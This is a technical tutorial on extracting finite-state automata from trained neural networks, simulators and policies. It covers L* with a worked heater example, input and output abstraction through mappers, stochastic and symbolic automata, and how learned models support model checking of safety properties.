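# Learning automata from neural simulators and policies by queries and sampled traces

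## What it means to learn an automaton from a neural network

Automata learning techniques build a finite-state model of a system from its observed inputs and outputs. The model has a fixed, usually small, number of states, and each input moves it to a next state and produces an output. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and engineers have used the resulting tools to find faults in network protocols and in card readers for internet banking. Trained neural networks are a newer target. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) treated a trained network as the unknown system in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They knew of no earlier attempt to apply exact learning, which works by asking questions about the system, to a given network.

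Outsiders cannot see the program in a card reader, but anyone who holds a neural network's weights can see its whole program. This helps surprisingly little, because the program is a long list of numbers. It therefore often makes sense to treat the network as a black box, by feeding it input sequences, recording the outputs, and looking for a small machine that behaves the same way.

### Simulators, policies and the two together

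A neural dynamics model is a trained network that maps a history of inputs to outputs, step by step. The classic architecture is the recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. With x for the input, z for the hidden state and y for the output, the network computes

zₜ = g(xₜ, zₜ₋₁) and yₜ = f(zₜ),

where training has fixed the functions f and g. Through z, the output at step 50 can depend on the input at step 1. As Weiss and colleagues note, such a network already is a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. To learn an automaton from it is to look for a finite machine with the same outputs, or nearly the same.

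A recurrent network that simulates a heater might receive h (heat) or o (off) at each step and output "alarm" on the third and every later consecutive h, and "ok" otherwise. This network is a toy version of a dynamics model, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines as a distribution over the next observation, given the interaction history and the current action. Robotics researchers build far larger ones. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how these simulators replace costly physical trials in training a robot's controller and help rank candidate actions afterwards. A finite-state model of the simulator alone takes actions as inputs and produces observations as outputs. It covers every sequence of actions, including those that no sensible controller would choose.

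A policy is a rule, here a network, that picks the next action from the observations so far. An automaton learned from the policy alone takes observations as input and outputs actions. If the policy has no memory, its action depends only on the current observation, so a machine with one state reproduces it. Automata are more useful when the policy carries a hidden state or runs in an environment that has a state of its own.

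A policy running in its environment is another system that can be modelled. Suppose a thermostat network chooses h or o, the heater simulator returns ok or alarm, and the thermostat chooses again. An outsider has no inputs left to choose, except perhaps a disturbance such as an open window, or the passing of time. A model of this loop covers less behaviour than a model of either network. If the thermostat never heats three times in a row, no alarm occurs in the loop, and the model contains nothing about how the thermostat would react to one. For reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) likewise separates models of the environment from models of an agent's behaviour in it. The phrase "system under learning" covers all of these cases, so a claim about a learned automaton is hard to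 interpret without knowing which one it concerns.

### Uses of a small model

The most immediate use of an extracted automaton is inspection. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) argue that explanations of individual predictions do little to characterise a network as a whole, and that a symbolic stand-in for the network gives an analyst something to reason about. There is some evidence that inspection finds errors that ordinary testing misses. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on simple formal languages until they reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. Extraction then showed that some of the networks had not learned the intended language, and it produced words that they misclassified. Because the languages were so simple, this result doesn't indicate how often large networks have such errors despite perfect test scores.

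A second use is formal verification, which needs a model small enough to search completely. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, lists safety verification among their purposes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which is more a research programme than a result, calls for simulators that come with a symbolic abstraction on which verification can operate. Learned models also help to compare agents. Given automata for two policies with the same inputs and outputs, a program can search for the shortest observation sequence on which their actions differ. Alternatively, one can learn a model of the environment and use it to find situations in which to test the policies against each other, as Muškardin did with deep reinforcement learning agents. That work used CASTLE, a method that learns finite models of environments with continuous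 states. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) also proposes using such models as runtime monitors, to flag unsafe behaviour while an agent acts.

All of this concerns how well the automaton matches the network, which may itself be wrong about the physical world. If a learned simulator of a heater mispredicts how real heaters behave, a faithful automaton will reproduce its mistakes.

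### Four kinds of machine

The simplest model is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols I, a transition function δ: Q × I → Q, an initial state q₀ and a set F ⊆ Q of accepting states. The automaton accepts an input sequence if following the transitions from q₀ ends in a state in F. The accepted sequences form its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its members. Muškardin gives the example of a coffee machine with two inputs, coin and button. Its DFA has three states and accepts the sequences that end with the machine dispensing coffee, so it accepts (coin, coin, button) and rejects (button, coin, coin).

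A Mealy machine has a finite set O of output symbols instead of accepting states, and an output function λ: Q × I → O that gives an output at every step based on the current state and the input. The same coffee machine needs only two states, "no coin yet" and "coin inserted". A coin produces a beep in either state. If a coin has been inserted, pressing the button produces coffee and returns the machine to "no coin yet". Otherwise, the button produces the idle output and leaves the state unchanged. A Mealy machine is a suitable model for a network that always gives the same outputs for the same input sequence.

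Many simulators draw their next observation at random, and these are usually modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). The transition function δ: Q × I → Dist(Q) maps each state and action to a probability distribution over next states, and the output function λ: Q → O maps each state to an observation. Suppose the coffee machine is faulty, so that after a coin is inserted, pressing the button yields coffee with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the machine resets and keeps the coin. This machine is an MDP with three states, whose observations are the idle display, the beep and the coffee.

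An observer who presses the faulty machine's button can tell which state it has reached by whether coffee or the idle display appears. An MDP is called a deterministic labelled MDP if, whenever δ(q, i) gives positive probability to two different states q′ and q″, their labels λ(q′) and λ(q″) differ. The current state, action and next observation then determine the next state. This would fail if the fault sometimes jammed the coin slot for good while the display showed the same idle message as after a harmless reset, because two different states would share one observation. The property matters for learning because each recorded trace, a sequence of actions and observations, then leads to exactly one state of the model, even though the system is random.

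### States as classes of histories

These definitions take the states as given, but a learner sees only inputs and outputs, so it needs a definition of state based on those alone. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, supplies one. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the language contains uw exactly when it contains vw. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states the theorem, a language is regular if and only if this relation has finitely many classes, and the classes are the states of the smallest DFA for it. Similarly, two histories of a Mealy machine are equivalent if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. For an MDP, the outputs must also have the same probabilities, which a learner can only estimate from a finite number of runs.

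For the heater this gives three classes. After o, or at the very start, the next two h inputs both produce ok. After a single h, the continuation h, h produces ok and then alarm, so this history belongs to a different class. After two h inputs, one more h produces an alarm at once. Three, four or forty h inputs in a row lead to nothing new, because from there, too, every further h produces an alarm and an o clears the count. The Mealy machine is this:

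| State | History | On input h | On input o |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (initial) | nothing yet, or the last input was o | ok, go to q₁ | ok, stay in q₀ |
| q₁ | exactly one h in a row | ok, go to q₂ | ok, go to q₀ |
| q₂ | two or more h in a row | alarm, stay in q₂ | ok, go to q₀ |

The network's hidden vectors may well differ after two, three and forty h inputs, but this doesn't matter under the definition, which depends only on future outputs. The number of states does depend on the type of machine. A DFA that accepts exactly the sequences ending in an alarm needs four states, because it must have separate states for "two h in a row" and "three or more".

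Some systems have infinitely many classes. One example is a network that accepts a string of brackets if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. After n opening brackets, exactly n closing brackets complete the string, so each n gives a separate class and no DFA has enough states. Da Silva and Yovine address this kind of nesting with grammars that go beyond regular languages.

### Safety properties and model checking

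A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens. It differs from other requirements in that a finite trace is enough to violate it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The heater never reaches a third consecutive h without an alarm" is a safety property, but "the heater is eventually switched off" is not, because an o could still follow any finite stretch of heating.

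Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive search of a finite model for a violation. To check the heater property, a program pairs each state of the Mealy machine with a counter that records whether the input so far ends in zero, one, or at least two h in a row. Only three of the nine possible pairs can occur: q₀ with zero, q₁ with one, and q₂ with two or more. Each has two possible inputs, so the program checks six steps. Only h in q₂ could break the rule, and its output is an alarm, as the rule requires. These six checks verify the property for all of the infinitely many input sequences. If the requirement were instead that no alarm ever occurs, the search would return the trace h, h, h as a violation.

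The result is a proof about the table. Suppose the network has a flaw and outputs ok on the 41st consecutive h. An exact Mealy machine for this network would need 42 states to count that far. If someone had learned the three-state machine instead, the model checker would give the same clean result, even though the network misses an alarm. The model checker's result applies to the network only if the automaton and the network agree, at least on the sequences that matter for the property.

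### Choosing inputs or receiving traces

Passive learning algorithms generalise from a fixed collection of traces, typically by merging histories whose recorded futures look alike. The ALERGIA family does this for probabilistic models. In active learning, the algorithm chooses input sequences and runs them on the system. The best-known example is L*.

Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, describe a general weakness of passive learning, which is that behaviour missing from the logs leads to an erroneous model. Suppose all the heater's traces come from a controller that never heats more than twice in a row. None of them contains an alarm, so a one-state machine that always outputs ok agrees with every trace. An active learner can find the alarm by trying h, h, h.

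Muškardin still recommends passive learning where interaction with the system is impossible or expensive, and traces from a running policy show which situations it encounters. Traces from a neural network can also include its hidden vectors. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, record these vectors and merge states whose vectors point in similar directions. The resulting automaton accepts every sequence in the data that the network accepted, but it may also accept sequences that the network rejects. With too little data, it may reject some that the network accepts. Methods that need hidden vectors work only with certain architectures. The black-box approach of da Silva and Yovine needs only the network's accept-or-reject decisions, so it applies equally to transformers, which underlie current language models and have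 no recurrent state to search.

### The teacher's two answers

In 1987 Dana Angluin gave active learning its current form, in which a learner that knows only the alphabet tries to identify an unknown automaton by questioning a teacher that knows it. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compared six kinds of question, including whether a proposed set is a subset or a superset of the target, but a "minimally adequate" teacher has to answer only two of these kinds.

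In a membership query, the learner asks whether a sequence belongs to the language. For machines with richer outputs, this becomes an output query, in which the learner asks what outputs the system produces on an input sequence, starting from reset. In an equivalence query, the learner submits its current automaton, the hypothesis, and asks whether it agrees with the system on every input sequence. If it does, learning ends. If not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ, and the learner uses it to refine the hypothesis.

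A trained network is an excellent teacher for the first kind of question. The learner resets the network, feeds in h, h, h and reads the outputs ok, ok, alarm. This answer is correct by definition, because the learner is trying to capture the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

The network cannot answer the second kind of query directly, because it only maps one input sequence at a time to outputs. No finite number of runs can settle the question either. The flawed heater network and the three-state machine give identical outputs on all 2⁴⁰ input sequences of length 40, more than a trillion, and first differ at length 41. Muškardin states that, in general, equivalence between a known automaton and a black box is undecidable unless one knows in advance the maximum number of states the black box can have. Access to the network's internals does not obviously solve the problem. Weiss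 and colleagues had full access to their networks' hidden states but still considered the problem likely to be intractable, so they used an approximation.

In practice, a test suite usually replaces the perfect teacher, as *Automata Learning* (2025) describes. It runs a finite set of sequences on both the system and the hypothesis, and if no outputs differ, the learner assumes they are equivalent.

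## Setting up the queries: resets, time steps and finite alphabets

An output query requires returning the system to the same starting point, feeding it one input at a time and reading one output for each. Few trained networks come in this form, so before learning starts, someone has to write a small program around the network that supplies a reset, a step and finite lists of input and output symbols. These choices determine what the automaton models, and a bad choice can make learning fail.

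### Reset and step

Recurrent networks need the least work. To reset one, the program sets the hidden vector to its fixed initial value. Each input is then one step of the network. The program can also save a copy of the vector after a long sequence and try many continuations from there. If it doesn't reset the vector between queries, the answers depend on earlier queries, so the same sequence can get different answers.

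A transformer has no such vector. It reads the whole sequence at once, and its output can depend directly on any input in it. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) lists the missing state space as one of two main challenges in adapting methods designed for recurrent networks. This is only a mild problem for output queries, because the program can append each new symbol and rerun the network on the whole sequence. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) puts a special symbol at the start of every sequence, so that the network also has an output before the first real input. In some transformers, each position can also draw on later ones, so the third output may change once a fourth input arrives. The program then has to run every prefix separately, so a query with 50 inputs takes 50 runs and 1,275 input symbols in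 total.

Only methods that look inside the network need a stand-in for the state. Adriaensen and Maene applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the activations just before the final output layer. They saw no need to train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer first, since the automaton would then describe the imitation. Their single-layer transformers were trained on sequences of 32 symbols. When a transformer had learned its language well, extraction usually recovered the correct automaton in at most 0.3 seconds. None of the transformers learned to recognise an odd number of ones in sequences longer than those in training, and one of the three extractions for this language hit the 30-second limit. When a transformer generalises this badly, the method returns a large automaton.

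For a policy in a simulator, the program has to reset both the simulator and any hidden state of the policy. Many reinforcement learning environments start from a random state, so the program must make every run start from the same one. Muškardin describes tasks that stop at a goal, at a bad state or after a maximum number of steps, but a Mealy machine still needs an output for every input after the episode ends. The program can keep returning "finished" for these inputs. It is better to switch off a pure step limit where possible, because an automaton that reproduces a cut-off after 200 steps has to count to 200.

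### Networks that sample their outputs

Learners in the L* family need a repeated query to get the same answer every time, but a simulator with random outputs may give different ones. The simplest fix is to reset the random number generator to the same seed whenever the network is reset. This makes every query repeatable, but it also makes the noise depend on the step number. Suppose a heater simulator misses one alarm in ten, and under the chosen seed the misses fall on steps 4, 19 and 23. To reproduce them, the automaton has to count steps, so the learner keeps adding states, and the resulting automaton describes the simulator's behaviour only under that seed.

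Alternatively, the program can take the most likely output at each step. The heater then never misses an alarm, and the three-state machine fits it exactly, but a safety analyst would want to know about the missed alarms. If a simulator feeds its own outputs back in as inputs, the automaton can also describe a rare run. For example, if the most likely output has a probability of 0.6 at each step, only 0.6% of ten-step runs consist entirely of most likely outputs.

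If the probabilities matter, the model has to be stochastic. Muškardin uses IOALERGIA, a member of the ALERGIA family, which estimates transition probabilities from counts of observed outputs. This takes a lot of data. For example, estimating a probability of 0.1 to within 0.02 with 95% confidence requires nearly 900 observations.

### The mapper

Most learners also need small alphabets, whereas networks typically take and produce vectors of real numbers. Muškardin notes that active learning with a large alphabet becomes "practically infinite" because the learner always finds new counterexamples. In passive learning, hardly any two traces look alike, so the learner merges no states. The usual remedy is a mapper, which Ali and colleagues describe as a component that translates between the learner and the system. It turns each abstract input into a concrete one and sorts each concrete output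 into a class.

A case from 2019 shows how this works in detail, although the system under learning was a conventional simulation and not a neural network. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (2019), Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues studied two remote-controlled trucks, a leader and a follower that keeps its distance automatically. The learner controlled only the leader's acceleration, through six symbols:

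| Abstract input | Acceleration of the leader | Held for |
|---|---|---|
| fast-acc | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 s |
| slow-acc | 0.7 m/s² | 0.5 s |
| const | 0 | 0.5 s |
| const_l | 0 | 2 s |
| brake | −0.7 m/s² | 0.5 s |
| hard-brake | −1.5 m/s² | 0.5 s |

In the other direction, the mapper sorted the distance between the trucks into seven ranges. The lowest range, below the 0.43-metre length of a truck, was "crash". An eighth output, "reverse", meant the leader was rolling backwards. After either output, the mapper repeated it until the next reset. This gave the automaton a trap state, so the learner did not have to explore what happens after a collision.

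The researchers ran about 260,000 tests over 841 rounds of learning and observed 2,841 collisions. The last hypothesis had 6,011 states and was still incomplete when they stopped. They had added the long const_l input after the learned automata showed that collisions were more likely when the trucks drove at constant speed for several steps. They used the automaton to steer new tests towards crashes rather than to model the system completely, and trained a recurrent network on the recordings to predict collisions. An incomplete automaton can still be a good source of tests. The network trained on 500 sequences from these tests misclassified 5.22% of the validation runs, compared with 7.23% for a network trained on 200,000 random sequences.

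The automaton would be a poor basis for a claim of safety even if learning had finished. In these tests the leader never accelerated at 1 m/s² and never changed its acceleration after only 0.3 seconds. The mapper took only one reading per input, an eighth of a second before the next input, so during const_l it ignored the first 1.875 seconds. If the follower had come too close and dropped back in that time, the automaton would not show it. In general, an automaton learned through a mapper covers only sequences of the representative inputs, observed at the sampling times. Extending a result to other inputs requires a separate argument, for instance that gentler braking by the leader is never more dangerous for the follower.

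### Bins that hide part of the state

The choice of output classes can also make a deterministic simulator look nondeterministic to anyone who mistakes the output class for the state. Consider a simulated room that starts at 10 degrees. In each minute of heating (h), the temperature moves halfway towards 30 degrees, and in each minute without heating (o), it moves halfway towards 10. The mapper outputs "cool" below 22 degrees and "warm" from 22 degrees up. After h, o the room is at 15 degrees, and after h, o, o it is at 12.5, so the mapper outputs "cool" both times. One more h brings the room to 22.5 degrees in the first case, which is warm, and to 21.25 in the second, which is still cool.

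An L*-style learner can handle this if the reset always restores 10 degrees and h always means one minute at full power. Each sequence of symbols then produces exactly one sequence of outputs, and the learner creates separate states for the two histories. But if the room sometimes starts at 12 degrees and sometimes at 16, both of which are cool, a single h leads to 21 degrees in one case and 23 in the other, so the same query sometimes returns "cool" and sometimes "warm". The same can happen if the mapper picks a different heating power each time it translates h. An algorithm for deterministic machines cannot correctly record two different answers to the same query.

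Finer bins reveal more of the state, but they can make the automaton much larger. In this example, the last input determines whether the temperature is in the upper or lower half of the range from 10 to 30 degrees, the input before that determines which half of that half it is in, and so on. With two equal bins, the output repeats the last input, so one state is enough. Four equal bins need two states, eight need four, and 1,024 bins, each about 0.02 degrees wide, need 512. The learner has to try every input in every state, so the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

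The number of states also depends on where the boundaries are. Two bins divided at 20 degrees need one state, but two bins divided at 22 need five. To predict whether the next h will bring the room to 22 degrees, the machine's state must record whether the room is already at 14 or above. Predicting that in turn requires a boundary at 18, which requires another at 26. This helps explain how eight output symbols could lead to more than 6,000 states for the trucks.

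### Choosing the abstraction

According to Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, researchers write the abstraction by hand in most practical applications. Muškardin gives the example of MQTT, a messaging protocol in which a connection request can contain any payload and any user name. Testers either fix one configuration or pick a few that they expect to represent the rest. This works well if they know the system, but with a neural network they often don't know which inputs it treats alike.

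For a safety check, some of the boundaries come from the property being checked. If a room must never exceed 26 degrees, one boundary must be at 26, because a bin from 25 to 27 would mix safe and unsafe temperatures. The truck length in the platooning study served the same purpose. Using only such thresholds keeps the output alphabet small, but the automaton then contains little information about anything else.

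Clustering derives the classes from data by grouping similar observations. CASTLE does this after reducing the number of dimensions. Clustering suits observations with too many components to bin sensibly by hand, but a cluster may contain observations from both sides of a safety threshold.

A fourth approach starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it when the same query gives two different answers. In *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (2011), Howar, Steffen and Merten did this during learning, so that nondeterminism leads to a finer alphabet instead of failure. If the symbol h covers some heating powers that leave the room cool and others that make it warm, the learner splits h into two symbols. It can only split a symbol after seeing a contradiction, so inputs that differ only in rare situations may share a symbol for a long time. In 2012 Aarts and colleagues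 constructed abstractions fully automatically, but only for systems that compare data values for equality and perform no operations on them, which rules out nearly every neural network. Pferscher and Aichernig instead accepted the nondeterminism in *Learning Abstracted Non-deterministic Finite State Machines* (2020) and merged similar states to keep the model small.

If a neural simulator has a known safety requirement, it probably makes sense to start with the requirement's thresholds and refine from there. Clustering is more useful for getting an overview of what a policy does.

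### Learners that keep infinite alphabets

Some algorithms avoid a fixed input alphabet by labelling transitions with conditions, such as "any number from 5 up to 7". *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) presents such an algorithm for machines with several outputs. It first learns an ordinary Mealy machine over a few concrete numbers and then generalises from them. Suppose that in some state the inputs 2, 7 and 10 have one effect and the input 5 has another. The algorithm guesses that all numbers from 5 to just below 7 behave like 5 and that all others behave like 2. If the true boundary is at 4, the algorithm corrects its guess when it receives a counterexample containing a 4.

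The proof that this process ends assumes that all counterexamples come from a finite set of "essential" inputs, which are enough to determine every condition. With k essential inputs and a target of n states, the algorithm needs at most n + k equivalence queries. Irie and colleagues tested it on two demonstration models from the simulation software Simulink. Learning the Mars helicopter model took 36 equivalence queries, about 6,500 output queries and 11 seconds. Learning the automatic gearbox model took 66 equivalence queries, about 86,000 output queries and 41 minutes. In both cases the program answered the equivalence queries by comparing the hypothesis with a known model of the target. Nobody has such a model of a neural network, and Irie and colleagues leave equivalence testing for black boxes to future work.

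*Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for exact thresholds. Its example is a temperature sensor and the pattern "a reading above 13/2 and at most 23/3, followed at some point by one above 13". Repeatedly halving the interval between 7 and 8 gives 7.5, 7.75, 7.625 and so on, but never reaches 23/3. The algorithm instead searches the Stern–Brocot tree, which contains every fraction exactly once, with simple fractions near the top. Each new fraction is formed by adding the numerators and the denominators of two earlier ones, so 7/1 and 8/1 give 15/2, and 15/2 and 8/1 give 23/3. Every rational threshold is therefore a finite number of steps from the root, and the search can skip along long branches.

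Earlier methods for such conditions required a teacher that always returns the smallest counterexample. Hagedorn and colleagues allow any counterexample and prove that the number of membership queries grows at most in proportion to n³ · log m, and the number of equivalence queries at most in proportion to n³. Here m is the length of the longest counterexample, and n is the size of the automaton, including the digits of its thresholds. The result applies to one number per time step. It is less useful for neural networks, because there is no reason to expect their decision boundaries to fall on short fractions, and the networks cannot answer equivalence queries.

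Slimi and colleagues learn lattice automata from neural networks with a passive method, so they need no equivalence queries. The user first divides the inputs into classes, such as positive and negative numbers. The algorithm then builds a prefix tree in which each edge carries the smallest interval that contains the values seen there. If four traces begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they share a first edge with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Before merging any states, one can check whether the classes are too coarse. If two sequences pass through the same classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the user has to try a finer division.

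Slimi and colleagues tested the method on number-valued versions of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages, using 1,000 traces of at most 20 steps for each. The automata agreed with the networks on 62.75% to 99.14% of sequences. Agreement was lowest for sequences that alternate between positive and negative numbers, where the network accepted but the automaton rejected 37.19% of the test sequences. Slimi and colleagues attribute such errors to too few traces. The networks were at least 95.9% accurate on all seven languages, so most of the disagreement came from the extraction.

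None of these automata can compare one input with an earlier one. A rule such as "the temperature rises at every step" has no fixed thresholds, and binning would hide the difference between 20.1, 20.4, 20.9 and the same readings in reverse. Register automata can make the comparison because they store past values. Two states and one register are enough for the temperature rule, with the register holding the last reading so the automaton can compare the next one with it.

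Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, learn such machines from networks that classify sequences. The user fixes the number of states and registers and a list of constants. The program then makes random changes to a candidate automaton and mostly keeps those that improve its accuracy on sequences labelled by the network. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with a lower probability the worse the candidate is. As a test of the search itself, they learned 18 artificial languages, with at least 99.4% accuracy on 17 and 79% on the other. RALib, an existing active learner for register automata, learned 15 of the 18 exactly within 30 seconds, but it failed or ran out of time on the three that need two registers.

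To compare an automaton with the network, the program draws 600 fresh sequences and rejects the automaton if the two disagree on more than 30. Passing one check gives 95% confidence that they agree on at least 90% of the sampling distribution. But the program may run up to ten rounds, and a bad automaton could pass by chance in any of them. Adding up the error probabilities guarantees only 50% confidence for the whole process. Drawing about 1,060 sequences per round would restore 95%, according to the correction that Hong and colleagues give.

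The program also requires that small changes to an input not change the automaton's output. Partly for this reason, only 38 of 190 runs, on both recurrent networks and transformers, ended with an accepted automaton. In 142 runs the program found a small change that altered the network's output, and 10 runs were inconclusive. The accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the validation sequences, with a median of 99.6%.

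## Learning a Mealy machine by asking questions

Learning can start once the network has a reset, a step and finite alphabets. Angluin described the L* algorithm in 1987 for DFAs. It stores all the information it gathers in one table. The original version records acceptance or rejection, while the version for Mealy machines records outputs. The heater is small enough that we can run the algorithm on it by hand.

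### The observation table

The learner keeps two sets of input sequences. The set S contains prefixes, which lead to states, and the set E contains suffixes, which are experiments to run from those states. At the start, S contains only the empty sequence ε, and E contains every sequence of one input. The upper part of the table has one row for each prefix in S. The lower part has one row for each sequence that extends a prefix in S by one input and is not itself in S. Both parts have one column for each suffix in E. To fill the cell in row s and column e, the learner resets the system, runs s followed by e, and records the outputs during e.

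Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix gives different outputs after them. If the rows are equal, the learner assumes that the prefixes lead to the same state until a new suffix separates them. This is the Myhill–Nerode definition of a state, except that the learner compares outputs on a short list of suffixes instead of all of them.

The learner can build a hypothesis when the table meets two conditions, which Koenders and Moerman (2024), in *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines*, state for this setting:

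- The table is closed if every row in the lower part equals some row in the upper part. Otherwise, some transition leads to a state that the hypothesis lacks. The learner then moves the unmatched row to the upper part and adds its one-input extensions below.
- The table is consistent if prefixes in S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same extra input. Otherwise, one state would need two successors for that input. If the rows after an extra input a differ in column e, the learner adds the suffix ae.

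The hypothesis has one state for each distinct row in the upper part of the table, and the row of ε is the initial state. Input a leads from the row of s to the row of sa, and the output is the entry in column a of the row of s.

### A run on the heater

The heater outputs "alarm" on the third and every later consecutive h, and "ok" otherwise. The first table is this:

| Part | Prefix | h | o |
|---|---|---|---|
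| upper | ε | ok | ok |
| lower | h | ok | ok |
| lower | o | ok | ok |

All rows are equal, so the table is closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has a single state that always outputs ok. The learner submits it in an equivalence query. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample h, h, h, or hhh for short, on which the heater outputs ok, ok, alarm. (With a real network, someone has to search for such a sequence.)

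The hypothesis is wrong about where the first h leads. It returns to its initial state, so it predicts the same outputs for hh after an h as at the start. In fact the outputs are ok, ok at the start and ok, alarm after an h. The suffix hh therefore separates ε from h, and the learner adds it as a column:

| Part | Prefix | h | o | hh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | ok | ok | ok, ok |
| lower | h | ok | ok | ok, alarm |
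| lower | o | ok | ok | ok, ok |

The row of h no longer matches any upper row, so the learner moves it up and adds rows for hh and ho. The row of hh is new as well, because its first entry is an alarm. After the learner moves that row up and adds hhh and hho, the table is closed:

| Part | Prefix | h | o | hh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | ε | ok | ok | ok, ok |
| upper | h | ok | ok | ok, alarm |
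| upper | hh | alarm | ok | alarm, alarm |
| lower | o | ok | ok | ok, ok |
| lower | ho | ok | ok | ok, ok |
| lower | hhh | alarm | ok | alarm, alarm |
| lower | hho | ok | ok | ok, ok |

The three upper rows are the three states of the heater, and the second equivalence query succeeds. The table has 21 cells but only 18 different sequences, because some cells repeat a sequence. For example, h followed by hh is the same as hh followed by h. Each run also gives the outputs for every prefix of its sequence, so a learner needs only 13 runs, with 43 input symbols in total, if it stores all answers, including the counterexample, and runs longer sequences first.

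Learning can easily stop too early. If the teacher had missed hhh, the learner would have returned its first hypothesis, a heater without an alarm. To prevent this, Adriaensen and Maene gave their learner all sequences of length three as starting examples, which would have been just long enough to include hhh.

### Processing a counterexample

A random search usually finds longer counterexamples, such as o, h, o, o, h, h, h. Only the last three inputs matter, and the learner must find where the hypothesis goes wrong. Rivest and Schapire showed how to do this by binary search. The learner cuts the sequence, replaces everything before the cut with the prefix in S for the state that the hypothesis has reached, and runs the result. With the one-state hypothesis this prefix is always ε, so the learner just drops the inputs before the cut. Dropping three inputs leaves ohhh, which still ends in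 an alarm. Dropping five leaves hh, which does not, and dropping four leaves hhh, which does. The hypothesis therefore goes wrong on the fifth input, and the inputs after it, hh, become the new column. This takes three queries, and a counterexample of 1,000 inputs would take about ten.

Angluin's original algorithm instead adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S. With hhh, this puts ε, h, hh and hhh in the upper part. The rows of ε and h are equal in the columns h and o, but appending h to each gives different rows, so the table is inconsistent and the learner adds the suffix hh. It learns the same machine but fills 27 cells instead of 21. If the learner adds only suffixes from counterexamples, the upper rows stay distinct, so it never has to repair an inconsistency.

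Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples, even correct ones, often made the automaton very large without making it generalise well, so their teacher always returned the shortest one available.

### Correctness and the number of queries

If the smallest Mealy machine for the system has n states and the teacher answers every equivalence query correctly, L* returns this machine, up to the names of the states, after at most n − 1 counterexamples. Any two distinct rows differ on a suffix that the learner has run, so no hypothesis has more than n states. The first hypothesis has at least one state and each counterexample adds at least one more, so there can be at most n − 1 counterexamples.

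The first half of this argument doesn't depend on the equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues make the same point about automata extracted from networks, where a concrete input justifies each separate state. If learning stops too early, the automaton therefore never has more states than the smallest exact machine, but some of its transitions can lead to the wrong state. It may then merge histories that the network distinguishes, or separate longer histories that the network treats alike. If no finite machine matches the network, learning may never stop.

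For a machine with n states and k inputs, the final table has kn + 1 rows and at most k + n − 1 columns if each counterexample adds only one suffix. The number of cells therefore grows roughly as kn² when there are many more states than inputs. If the longest counterexample has length m, binary search adds about log₂ m queries per counterexample. Angluin's original method needs on the order of kn²m queries, because each counterexample can add m rows.

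Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, proved an exact bound for L#, a newer algorithm, in the proof assistant Agda. It needs at most

(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together, whether an output query returns all outputs or only the last one. For the heater, with k = 2 and n = m = 3, the bound is 45.

Wissmann also proved that no learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no" and gives no counterexamples. The proof uses an automaton that accepts a single secret word. For a 20-letter word over a two-letter alphabet, the automaton has only 22 states, but in the worst case the learner has to try all 2²⁰ words of that length, about a million. A network with one rare failure presents the same problem. L* and its successors need few queries only if the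 teacher can find the failure and return it as a counterexample.

To try to save queries, a learner can leave the outputs unspecified on input sequences that no sensible controller would produce. It then looks for the smallest automaton that separates the sequences it must accept from those it must reject. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) presents an algorithm that always finds such an automaton, but the proved bound on the number of membership queries is exponential in the number of states.

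### Discrimination trees and L#

In the heater's final table, the column hh alone tells the three states apart, so the eight cells under h and o in the lower part are redundant. In 1994 Kearns and Vazirani presented a learner, usually called KV, that uses a discrimination tree to avoid such cells. Each inner node carries a suffix, each branch corresponds to the outputs for that suffix, and each leaf is a state. To find where a transition leads, the learner runs the suffix at the root, follows the branch for the outputs it observes, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf. The heater needs one inner node, hh, with three branches. In a larger machine, the learner tests each sequence only with the suffixes on its path through the tree, not with every suffix it has found.

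A long counterexample can still leave a long suffix in the tree, and the learner then runs that suffix repeatedly. Isberner, Howar and Steffen's TTT algorithm (2014) replaces such suffixes with shorter ones during learning.

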